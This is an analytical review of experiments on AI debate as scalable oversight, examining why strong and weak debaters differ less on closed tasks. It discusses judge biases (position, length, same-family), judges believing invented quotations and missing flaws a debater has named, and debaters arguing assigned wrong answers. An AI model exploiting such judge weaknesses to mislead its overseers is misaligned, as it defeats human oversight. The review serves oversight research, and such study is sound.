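The strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, also made some random errors. When Khan and colleagues ran it several times on each debate and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by four percentage points, and three votes were enough to get this gain. Voting cancels errors that vary from one attempt to the next but not errors the judge makes every time.

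On closed tasks, a stronger judge recognises good arguments more often, which widens the gap between debaters, but it can also answer more questions on its own, which narrows the gap. A comparison with a single judge can't show which effect is larger.

### Biases that narrow the gap and biases that distort it

Position bias narrows the gap between stronger and weaker debaters. Khan and colleagues found the largest bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo among the judges they tested. They also tried GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, and it always chose answer A. With that judge, any two debaters would tie after each had defended both answers. Even GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the order changed, and Khan and colleagues report that in 25% of cases it did so while remaining more than 98% confident.

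Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured the answer in one position, and did so more in debate than in consultancy or direct answering. Judging each debate in both orders makes the ratings fairer but doesn't restore the gap between stronger and weaker debaters, because each debater still wins half of the debates decided by position. Kenton and colleagues don't say whether the bias was larger on closed tasks, so it isn't clear that the bias contributes to compression.

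A judge's preference for longer arguments widens the measured gap if the stronger debater writes more, and narrows or even reverses it if the weaker one does. Khan and colleagues ran a small tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with length. In their main experiments, they discarded arguments outside 70 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues describe only an instruction not to exceed 150 words, which leaves more room for differences in length.

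A judge's preference for text from its own family of models would also distort the gap. Four of the five debaters that Kenton and colleagues compared by task type were Google models, as was the judge. If the judge favoured Google's models, GPT-3.5 would appear further behind the Gemini debaters than the quality of its arguments justified. If the judge also relied more on familiar style when arguments were hard to assess, and closed tasks made them harder to assess, this bias would widen GPT-3.5's gap to the Gemini debaters on those tasks rather than compress it. Accuracy in self-play avoids the problem because both debaters are the same model.

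Judges may also trust claims they shouldn't. Khan and colleagues found that judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. Weaker debaters invented more of their quotations, so judges who believe unverified quotations narrow the gap between weaker and stronger debaters.

On extractive tasks, the program that checks quotations does some of the checking the judge would otherwise have to do. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, judge accuracy fell because debaters with the incorrect answer could lie more easily. Closed tasks have no such program, so the judge has to notice a false claim about chemistry or an invalid step in a proof on its own. This is a reason to expect the same judge to have more trouble telling good arguments from bad ones on closed tasks. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates about mathematics may need their own tools,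 such as simulators.

### Mistakes after a debater has named the flaw

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates on closed tasks in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, gave the wrong verdict. Half were on PrOntoQA logic problems and half were on TruthfulQA questions.

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The judge was inattentive and the incorrect side steered it to part of the question | 0 | 2 |
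| The correct side argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
| The question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| The judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

In the PrOntoQA debates, the debater with the correct answer had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this. A stronger debater might have explained the flaw more clearly but could hardly have done more. With such a judge, a strong debater that finds the flaw may get the same verdict as a weak one that misses it.

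In Khan and colleagues' debates on QuALITY, by contrast, human judges went wrong most often because the correct side used evidence poorly. This difference fits the idea that debater skill matters less on closed tasks because the judge can't make use of it.

That comparison has several weaknesses. The QuALITY judges were people and the PrOntoQA judge was a model, so the difference may come from the judges rather than the tasks. With only 12 PrOntoQA transcripts, 11 judge failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 65% to 99%. PrOntoQA is also unusual among closed tasks because every question can be settled by following a chain of stated premises, and the TruthfulQA errors had more varied causes. Finally, Kenton and colleagues selected only debates that went wrong, all between strong debaters, so their analysis doesn't show how often the judge rewarded a good argument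 or whether weak debaters would have done worse.

The same model can find a flaw as a debater and miss it as a judge. One possible reason is that the debaters had private notes to work in, while the judges normally answered straight away, and a logic problem with many steps is hard to solve without writing out the steps. This is at best part of the reason, because written reasoning did not generally help the judges.

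### When a critic helps a judge who can see the problem

Elasky and colleagues also examined whether judges check what they read, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles that the judge could see. The critic was another copy of the model that proposed the solution. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The measure of the judge's performance is macro-F1, which averages separate scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Each score combines the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies with how often it is right when it says a solution is of that kind. If 74% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of about 42%. This difference matters because a one-sided defence makes judges more inclined to accept a solution.

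| Debater and judge | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked claims in consultancy | Judge checked claims in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
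| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, among reviewed transcripts in which it reached the right verdict. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges nearly always did this. In the other two, they did so less often when a critic was present, and mostly summarised what the critic had written. Each rate is based on 51 to 89 transcripts, so it is uncertain by about 10 to 13 percentage points, but the drop from 82% to 31% is far larger than that.

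Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic classifies solutions better than the unaided judge and the judge treats the critic's claims as something to check.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one debate that worked and one that failed. In the successful debate, the problem was to construct a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic gave the correct minimum and a test case with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the total must be at least 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the test case and rejected the program.

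In the failed debate, with gpt-oss-20B as judge, the proposer's program worked for every *n* from 1 upwards but gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The critic pointed this out. The judge's table of checks included a special rule for *n* = 0 that wasn't in the program, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection. As in many of the PrOntoQA debates, the judge was given the decisive point and still got the answer wrong.

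This example shows that a judge can fail to use a good objection, but the overall results don't show how often that explains a lack of benefit. In both unsuccessful pairings, the judge failed to check claims, but the critic was also no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so even a judge who checked every claim might have gained nothing. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with a much stronger critic would distinguish between these explanations. If the judge still gained little, its failure to check claims would be the more likely cause.

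The experiment compares debate with consultancy, so it doesn't measure the gap between stronger and weaker debaters, but it does suggest when one might appear. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 in debate was within three points of the critic's. A judge who follows the critic that closely would probably do better with a better critic, even though the judge can see the whole problem. The gain may be much smaller for a judge who doesn't check the critic's claims.

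Elasky and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-122B judge the same transcripts in place of Qwen3.5-35B. The larger judge raised macro-F1 from 69% to 81% in consultancy, but the score stayed at about 83% to 84% in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. In the QuALITY tournament, a stronger judge widened the differences between debaters. The two results measure different things, but they are compatible because a stronger judge on QuALITY could improve only by making better use of the debate, whereas the judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could also assess the solution unaided.

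The size of the gains depends on the prompt. The original instructions told judges to be sceptical of the proposer, which lowered Qwen3.5-35B's score in consultancy more than in debate. With simpler instructions, the gain for that pairing was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. For gpt-oss-20B, the simpler instructions lowered the scores in both formats, and debate still gave no clear benefit.

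Five pairings are also too few to separate the two conditions from general ability, because the successful pairings were the most capable ones. The intervals for the unsuccessful pairings rule out a large benefit from debate, but a benefit of about three points is still possible.

Letting judges check claims doesn't always help, either. The forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes debates in which judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters could put a limited number of factual questions to a reliable source. Both failed more often than when they could ask no questions, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Perhaps a judge who can check only a few claims gives those claims too much weight. The successful judges worked through the critic's objection, which is different from looking up isolated facts.

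### A judge trained on debates

Training judges on debates might help them recognise better arguments. Kenton and colleagues suggest this because they suspect that standard training prepares models to answer questions directly but not to judge debates. Khan and colleagues had already tried it on QuALITY with 569 examples from debates between people. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo to predict the correct answer raised its accuracy to about the level of Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate.

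Charlie George, in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024), tried the same approach on closed questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option to set against the correct one. George trained each judge on 500 complete debates with the correct answers, and a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. The blind judge is a fairer baseline than an untrained model, because training on the questions alone could also raise accuracy.

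| Judge | No debate | Debates by GPT-4o | Debates by GPT-4o with best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.3% | 79.8% |

George describes the improvement as between five and six percentage points, though the individual gains range from about four to seven. Each accuracy figure comes from 1,000 test questions and has a margin of error just under three points, so the differences between ordinary and best-of-4 debates could easily be due to chance.

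The trained GPT-3.5 judge was also more accurate with debaters that had higher Elo ratings. Kenton and colleagues couldn't clearly find this trend on closed tasks, where their debaters differed less. George's result suggests that a gap between debaters can appear on closed questions when the judge is weaker than the strongest debaters and has learned to use their arguments. But George ran no extractive tasks for comparison, so the gap could be smaller than it would be with a text hidden from the judge.

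An untrained GPT-3.5 judge ranked the debaters in a similar order, so it apparently detected some of the difference in their skill. But none of the debaters made it more accurate than the blind judge.

Julian Michael, who co-wrote several of the QuALITY studies, objected in the comments that the judge's accuracy could have fallen with the weaker debaters, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5, because their debates were less like its training data, rather than because their arguments were worse. George had trained the judge on debates by GPT-4o, and models often do worse on unfamiliar material. Michael found the Elo trend harder to explain this way, but would have been more convinced if best-of-4 had also raised Elo.

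George replied that the Elo difference between ordinary and best-of-4 debaters was within the margin of error, and that the ratings stay roughly the same with an untrained judge. George also expected the graph to look much the same if a separate judge were trained on each debater's own debates.

The reply answers the objection for Elo, because an untrained judge has no training debates to favour. It is less conclusive for accuracy, where the graph with separate judges is a prediction, though one other result gives that prediction some support. With GPT-3.5 as both debater and trained judge, accuracy was 69.8%, about three points lower than with GPT-4o as debater. If George trained that judge on GPT-3.5's own debates, as seems likely, unfamiliar material can't explain the difference. But the difference is barely larger than the margin of error, and the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* later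 described George's results as "very preliminary".

George tried to make every debater familiar to a single judge by training it on debates of varying quality, with debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but this didn't work. According to George, the judge presumably learned to ignore the debates, in which case it would also have stopped distinguishing strong debaters from weak ones.

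## How much the question gives debaters to argue with

A judge can reward the better argument only if the debaters' arguments differ in quality. On some questions, a strong model and a weak one may write much the same thing, because there is only one obvious point to make or because neither knows enough to make any. The performance gap would then be small even if the judge were perceptive and had no idea of the answer.

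Closed and extractive tasks differ in how much evidence the debaters can draw on, in how defensible the wrong answers are, and probably in how much the debaters know. The limited choice of two fixed answers can't by itself explain the smaller gap on closed tasks, because extractive tasks have two fixed answers as well. The length of the debates can't either, since Kenton and colleagues set the same 150-word limit on every type of task and based all their Elo ratings on a single round.

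### Choosing evidence from a long text

The stories in the QuALITY debates run by Khan and colleagues had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or a little over 5,000 words. A debater could write at most 450 words over three rounds, so even if it only quoted the story, it could show the judge less than a tenth of it. In the Elo comparison by Kenton and colleagues, which used somewhat shorter stories and only an opening argument, a debater could show at most about 4%. A debater therefore gains an advantage just by picking the right passages.

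The judge depended heavily on quotations, and in the test by Khan and colleagues it did best when it read only the quotations. But they used only one debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, so the test doesn't show whether strong debaters choose better quotations than weak ones.

In the tournament transcripts, stronger debaters invented fewer quotations, used longer ones, and repeated fewer of them. Claude 2.1 quoted more often than GPT-4-Turbo, but in shorter pieces. Best-of-N and revision after criticism also increased the number of accurate quotations from every model, so the pattern isn't only a difference between GPT-4-Turbo and the rest. The link between quotation and debating strength is still a correlation, and a model that quotes accurately is probably better at other things too.

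Even the best debater sometimes used evidence poorly when arguing for the correct answer, and this contributed to 67% of the human judges' wrong verdicts in debates. The debater sometimes missed decisive passages or repeated a quotation from an earlier round instead of adding a new one. Some questions also gave it less direct evidence to quote. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference from the text. These categories overlap.

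A closed question gives debaters far less material. In a debate about a GSM8K problem, the debaters and the judge all see the same two short programs. Debaters can also use what they remember from training, which covers far more than any story, but the judge has no software to confirm that a remembered fact is real. Choosing the best fact may therefore help a debater less than choosing the best quotation.

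This explanation is hard to separate from the one about the judge's ignorance, since quotations matter so much because the judge hasn't read the story. Researchers could test them separately by giving the debaters only the page that contains the relevant passages, while still hiding the whole story from the judge. The judge would know as little as before, but the debaters would have much less to search. If the gap between a strong and a weak debater shrank, the reduction would show how much of it came from finding evidence. If the gap stayed the same, the stronger debater's advantage would have to come from how it uses evidence.

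### Wrong answers that nobody can defend

Half of all debating positions are wrong, and some wrong answers have almost no good arguments in their favor. Khan and colleagues found it very hard to get persuasive proofs of the wrong answer on MMLU, a set of school and college questions. Debaters often conceded. Others put an error in their working to reach the assigned answer, then admitted the error. Khan and colleagues expected models trained to be helpful, but without the usual honesty training, to debate such questions better. Kenton and colleagues would like their own study repeated with such models.

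Concessions were rarer on QuALITY. A long story usually contains some passages that seem to support a wrong answer, and the experimenters chose the most tempting wrong option. In most of the closed sets, the wrong options were random or mechanically negated, which probably made them harder to defend regardless of what the judge could see.

The effect of concessions on the gap depends on which debaters concede. In the next table, the stronger debater wins 76% of the debates in which nobody concedes, a lead of 200 Elo points. Without concessions, the judge is right in 60% of the weaker debater's self-play debates and 76% of the stronger one's. A debater that is willing to concede does so in 60% of the debates in which it has the wrong answer, and the judge always accepts the concession.

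| Who concedes | Aggregate Elo gap | Judge accuracy with the weaker debater | Judge accuracy with the stronger debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 60% | 76% |
| Both | 73 | 84% | 90% |
| Only the stronger | 22 | 60% | 90% |
| Only the weaker | 278 | 84% | 76% |

If only the stronger debater concedes, perhaps because only it realises that its answer is wrong, the Elo gap almost disappears while the accuracy gap nearly doubles. Kenton and colleagues found that both gaps were smaller on closed tasks and that the advantage of arguing for the correct answer was larger. Both findings fit the row in which both debaters concede, but a judge who already knows 60% of the answers would produce the same numbers. Counting the concessions in the transcripts would distinguish the two explanations, but Kenton and colleagues don't report a count.

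They report that their strongest debater, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the correct answer on 88% of extractive questions, after reading the article, and on 84% of closed ones when it was free to choose. When it had to defend the wrong answer, it was therefore arguing against the answer it would have chosen about equally often on both types of task. If it conceded more on closed tasks, this was probably because it found less to support the wrong answer, rather than because it more often identified that answer as wrong.

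Researchers could test this directly by running the same MMLU or GPQA questions twice with the same judge, changing only the wrong option from a random one to the most tempting one. If indefensible answers cause the compression, the gap between a strong and a weak debater should widen when the wrong option is more tempting. For two fairly evenly matched debaters, about 95 debates on each version would measure the change to within 100 points on the usual Elo scale. A tempting option would also mislead the judge more often, so researchers would need the judge's unaided answers to both versions and could then compare only the questions on which the judge did equally well.

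George's experiment on MMLU-Pro is a partial precedent. It used tempting wrong options and found a link between debater ratings and judge accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues couldn't clearly see on closed tasks. But George had also trained the judge on debates, so either the wrong options or the training could explain the different result.

### Debaters who know too little, or all know enough

Having a defensible answer doesn't help a debater that doesn't understand the subject, as with the GPT-4 debaters that Khan and colleagues tried on GPQA. GPT-4 scored below 40% on these four-option questions, and a model that guesses whenever it is unsure needs to know only about 20% of the answers to score 40%. So on most of the questions, neither debater could have explained why its answer was right, and the judge had to choose between two fluent guesses. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, two of the debaters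 that Kenton and colleagues compared on these questions, probably knew no more.

At the other extreme, a question can be so easy that every debater makes the decisive point. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* describes both extremes with one curve. Engels and colleagues suppose that skill at a particular game, $E$, depends on a player's general ability, $g$, as follows:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

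Below $g_1$, players are too weak for differences in ability to matter. In chess, for example, a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill at the game. Above $g_2$, everyone plays perfectly and further ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

The researchers tested the curve on a game called Counting-to-21, using programs written by language models. Two players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning method is to move to 1 and then to 6, 11, 16 and 21 on successive turns. This is always possible because the player can choose a number that, added to the opponent's last move, makes five. As expected, the ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose through the middle of the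 range and levelled off once models had found the method. Some models at the lower end didn't fit well, which Engels and colleagues attributed partly to the limits of Chatbot Arena ratings as a measure of general ability.

The upper plateau of this game resembles a debate on an easy question. When two perfect programs play, the one that moves first always wins, so they finish level if each moves first in half of the games. Similarly, if the debater with the correct answer always wins, the Elo gap between two debaters who each defend both answers is zero, while the advantage of having the correct answer is as large as it can be.

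The next table applies the curve to three invented debaters, with general ability of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 and $\alpha = 1$.

| Question set | Ability at which skill starts to rise | Ability at which it stops rising | Gap between weak and middling debater | Gap between middling and strong debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to all three | 900 | 1,500 | 200 | 200 |
| Too hard for most | 1,300 | 1,700 | 0 | 100 |
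| Too easy for most | 700 | 1,100 | 100 | 0 |

Hard questions narrow the gaps between weaker debaters, and easy questions narrow the gaps between stronger ones. If the five closed sets that Kenton and colleagues used included both kinds, the average gaps over all five would look compressed, but for opposite reasons. A researcher with enough debates could check this by rating the debaters on each set separately. The weakest debaters should have similar ratings on GPQA, and the strongest should on the easiest set.

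The curve is only a way of organising such predictions, because nobody has shown that persuasiveness in debate follows it. Engels and colleagues found flat debater ratings, but they measured debaters against judges rather than against each other, so the ratings neither support nor contradict the idea.

### When models can answer nearly every question

A question set is saturated when the best models answer almost all its questions correctly, so it no longer shows which of them is better. A saturated set can still show which model debates better. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the QuALITY questions correctly when it could read the story, but after debates between copies of it, the judge was right only 76% of the time. Knowing the answer was evidently less difficult than finding the passages that would prove it to a judge who hadn't read the story.

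On closed questions, debaters have less to argue about once they know the answer. The debater on the correct side can state the proof, and their opponent knows it is sound. Skill then matters only in explaining the proof to a judge who can't produce it, who must therefore be weaker than the debaters. In the main Elo comparison by Kenton and colleagues, however, the judge was as capable as the strongest debater.

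Saturation would therefore distort a repeat of the 2024 comparison with newer models. Suppose the judge and all the debaters can answer 95% of the closed questions. In a sample of 128 questions, the size of each set in Kenton and colleagues' main experiments, each model would get about six wrong. On nearly all the others, the judge could answer correctly without the debate, and the debater arguing for the wrong answer could have picked the right one. If the debates didn't change the judge's correct answers, a gap of 200 Elo points would shrink to about 18. That result would show that the questions had become too easy for these models, but it would be weak evidence about whether debating skill matters on closed tasks in general.

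The QuALITY questions would not become easier for the judge in the same way, because even a very capable judge can't work out what happens in a story it has never read. As models improve, the gap on old closed questions should shrink while the gap on hidden stories remains, and compression would appear to grow from one generation of models to the next. The main threat to QuALITY is memorisation. The stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so newer judges may have been trained on them. Khan and colleagues checked that their judge scored no better than chance without the story, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to check again.

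A fair repeat would need closed questions that the strongest debaters can answer and explain, that weaker debaters find difficult, and that the judge can't answer alone. Questions about little-known facts may not be enough, because recent proprietary models could already answer most of them in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues. A much weaker judge would be unable to answer the questions alone, but the wrong answers would be no easier to defend, and the judge might not follow the explanation.

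### More rounds did not make judges more accurate

Results so far don't show that longer debates help, though they should if current debates give debaters too little room to show their skill, at least on stories that contain more evidence than fits into one argument. Khan and colleagues extended debates on QuALITY to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge held steady, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round. Model judges did best after only one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. Arnesen and colleagues, who trained a debater on QuALITY, also found that one round was as good as two.

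Khan and colleagues infer from this that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate continues, which would cancel out the benefit of new evidence. But in best-of-N, where GPT-4-Turbo scores every candidate argument for persuasiveness, scores in later rounds fell for the wrong side and rose for the correct side. The two findings may be compatible, because the scoring compares each candidate with a stock sentence rather than the opponent's actual argument for that round. A wrong argument can look weak on its own and still make a good opposing argument less persuasive. The correct side may also have run out of good quotations and begun to repeat itself, as it did in some of the debates that human judges got wrong.

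The human judges' experience suggests that rebuttals matter on QuALITY, although Kenton and colleagues suspect that the first round already contains what the judge needs, so that pointing out an opponent's errors may bring no advantage. In 26% of the judges' wrong verdicts on debates, the debater with the correct answer had failed to respond adequately to its opponent. Of the 16 judges who filled in a survey, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and seven would have found more than three rounds useful.

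None of these tests measured the gap between unequal debaters, because each used two copies of the same model. Both sides therefore had the same extra opportunity to argue. Even if longer debates left accuracy unchanged for every model in self-play, they could still increase a strong debater's advantage over a weak one in cross-play, because the strong debater could answer objections that the weak one can't.

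Kenton and colleagues calculated their Elo ratings from opening arguments only. In a debate about a story, much of a debater's skill shows in the opening, where it presents its best quotations. On a GPQA question, where each answer is only a short option, a debater doesn't see its opponent's reasoning until the opening is over. If strong debaters are mainly better at rebutting that reasoning, the ratings would not measure that advantage, and compression would partly result from stopping the debate too early. This is less of a problem on GSM8K and PrOntoQA, where the answer options contain the whole program or chain of reasoning, so a debater can attack the wrong one from the start.

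Running the same pairings for three rounds would show whether the gaps on closed tasks widen. They may not widen much, since the judge in the PrOntoQA transcripts often ignored a flaw after a debater had identified it.

### Debates on questions with no correct answer

If a shortage of defensible positions narrows the gap on closed tasks, the gap should be wider on questions where both sides have a real case, even when there is no text to quote. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues on moral dilemmas and contested questions, OpenAI's o3 was clearly ahead of the other three models. It won more than 70% of its debates overall, equivalent to a lead of at least 147 Elo points over an average opponent. When both sides wrote at the same time, the difference between the two models was statistically significant in all six pairings. For comparison, on the QuALITY stories, 201 points separated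 GPT-4-Turbo from GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with best-of-16. Large gaps are evidently possible when the judge can see everything the debaters see.

The gap appeared even though the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually picked the same side of a question no matter which model defended it. Both models in a pair argued both sides, and the significance tests excluded ties, in which neither model did better overall, leaving 185 results. Six pairs of models and 145 questions make 870 possible results, so if the researchers counted each pair once per question, only about a fifth of the comparisons had a winner. Skill would then have mattered in a minority of comparisons, but in enough of them to separate all four models.

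These debates also help to explain why debaters concede on MMLU. Carro and colleagues asked GPT-5-chat to compare arguments that the same model had written for and against the position it favoured beforehand. GPT-5-chat judged that the arguments against the model's own position were clearer and more relevant, and that they cited more evidence. Models trained to be honest can therefore write a good case for a view they don't hold, if there is a case to make. This makes it more likely that debaters concede on MMLU because the wrong answer has no support, rather than because they refuse to argue against their own view. The inference isn't secure, because defending a position they don't favour on a moral dilemma isn't lying in the way that defending a false statement about chemistry is. Models were also more persuasive in the debates themselves when they argued for the position they favoured.

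Competitive debating gives debaters even more to argue with, since organisers choose motions that both sides can argue. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, took 66 motions from Chinese debating competitions and recorded 200 debates between AI systems and ten experienced human debaters. Their system, Agent4Debate, divides the work among four copies of a model, which search for material, plan the case, write the speech and review it. They built versions of it on seven models and added two simpler systems for comparison. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a summary. A scoring program based on GPT-4o-mini and a panel of three human judges assessed the debates separately, producing two sets of Elo ratings. The best version of Agent4Debate performed about as well as the human debaters.

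These ratings measure the size of the gaps less precisely than the number of debates suggests. Nine AI systems form 36 pairs, so 200 debates would average fewer than six per pair, even if all of them had been between AI systems. If the debates were spread evenly, the margin of error for the gap between two evenly matched systems would be about 135 points. The systems also used a search engine, so they could bring in facts that the judges had never seen. Although the motions had no hidden text, they weren't closed tasks, in which both sides and the judge have the same information.

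The spread of ratings in either study can't be compared directly with the spread on closed tasks in 2024. An Elo gap depends on which models take part, and the gap in general ability between o3 and GPT-4o may be larger than the gaps between debaters in another study. It also depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose a judge less capable than all four debaters, whereas the main judge in the study by Kenton and colleagues was as strong as any debater. The debates also differed in length, with three turns of about 200 words in one study and a single opening of at most 150 words in the other.

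A sound comparison would have the same debaters argue contested questions and closed factual ones before the same judge. Neither type gives debaters a text that the judge can't see, so unequal access to information could not explain a wider gap on the contested questions. Researchers would also need to record the judge's opinion on each question before the debate and compare questions on which it was equally undecided. Otherwise, the gap might be wider only because the judge had fewer fixed views about moral dilemmas than about chemistry.
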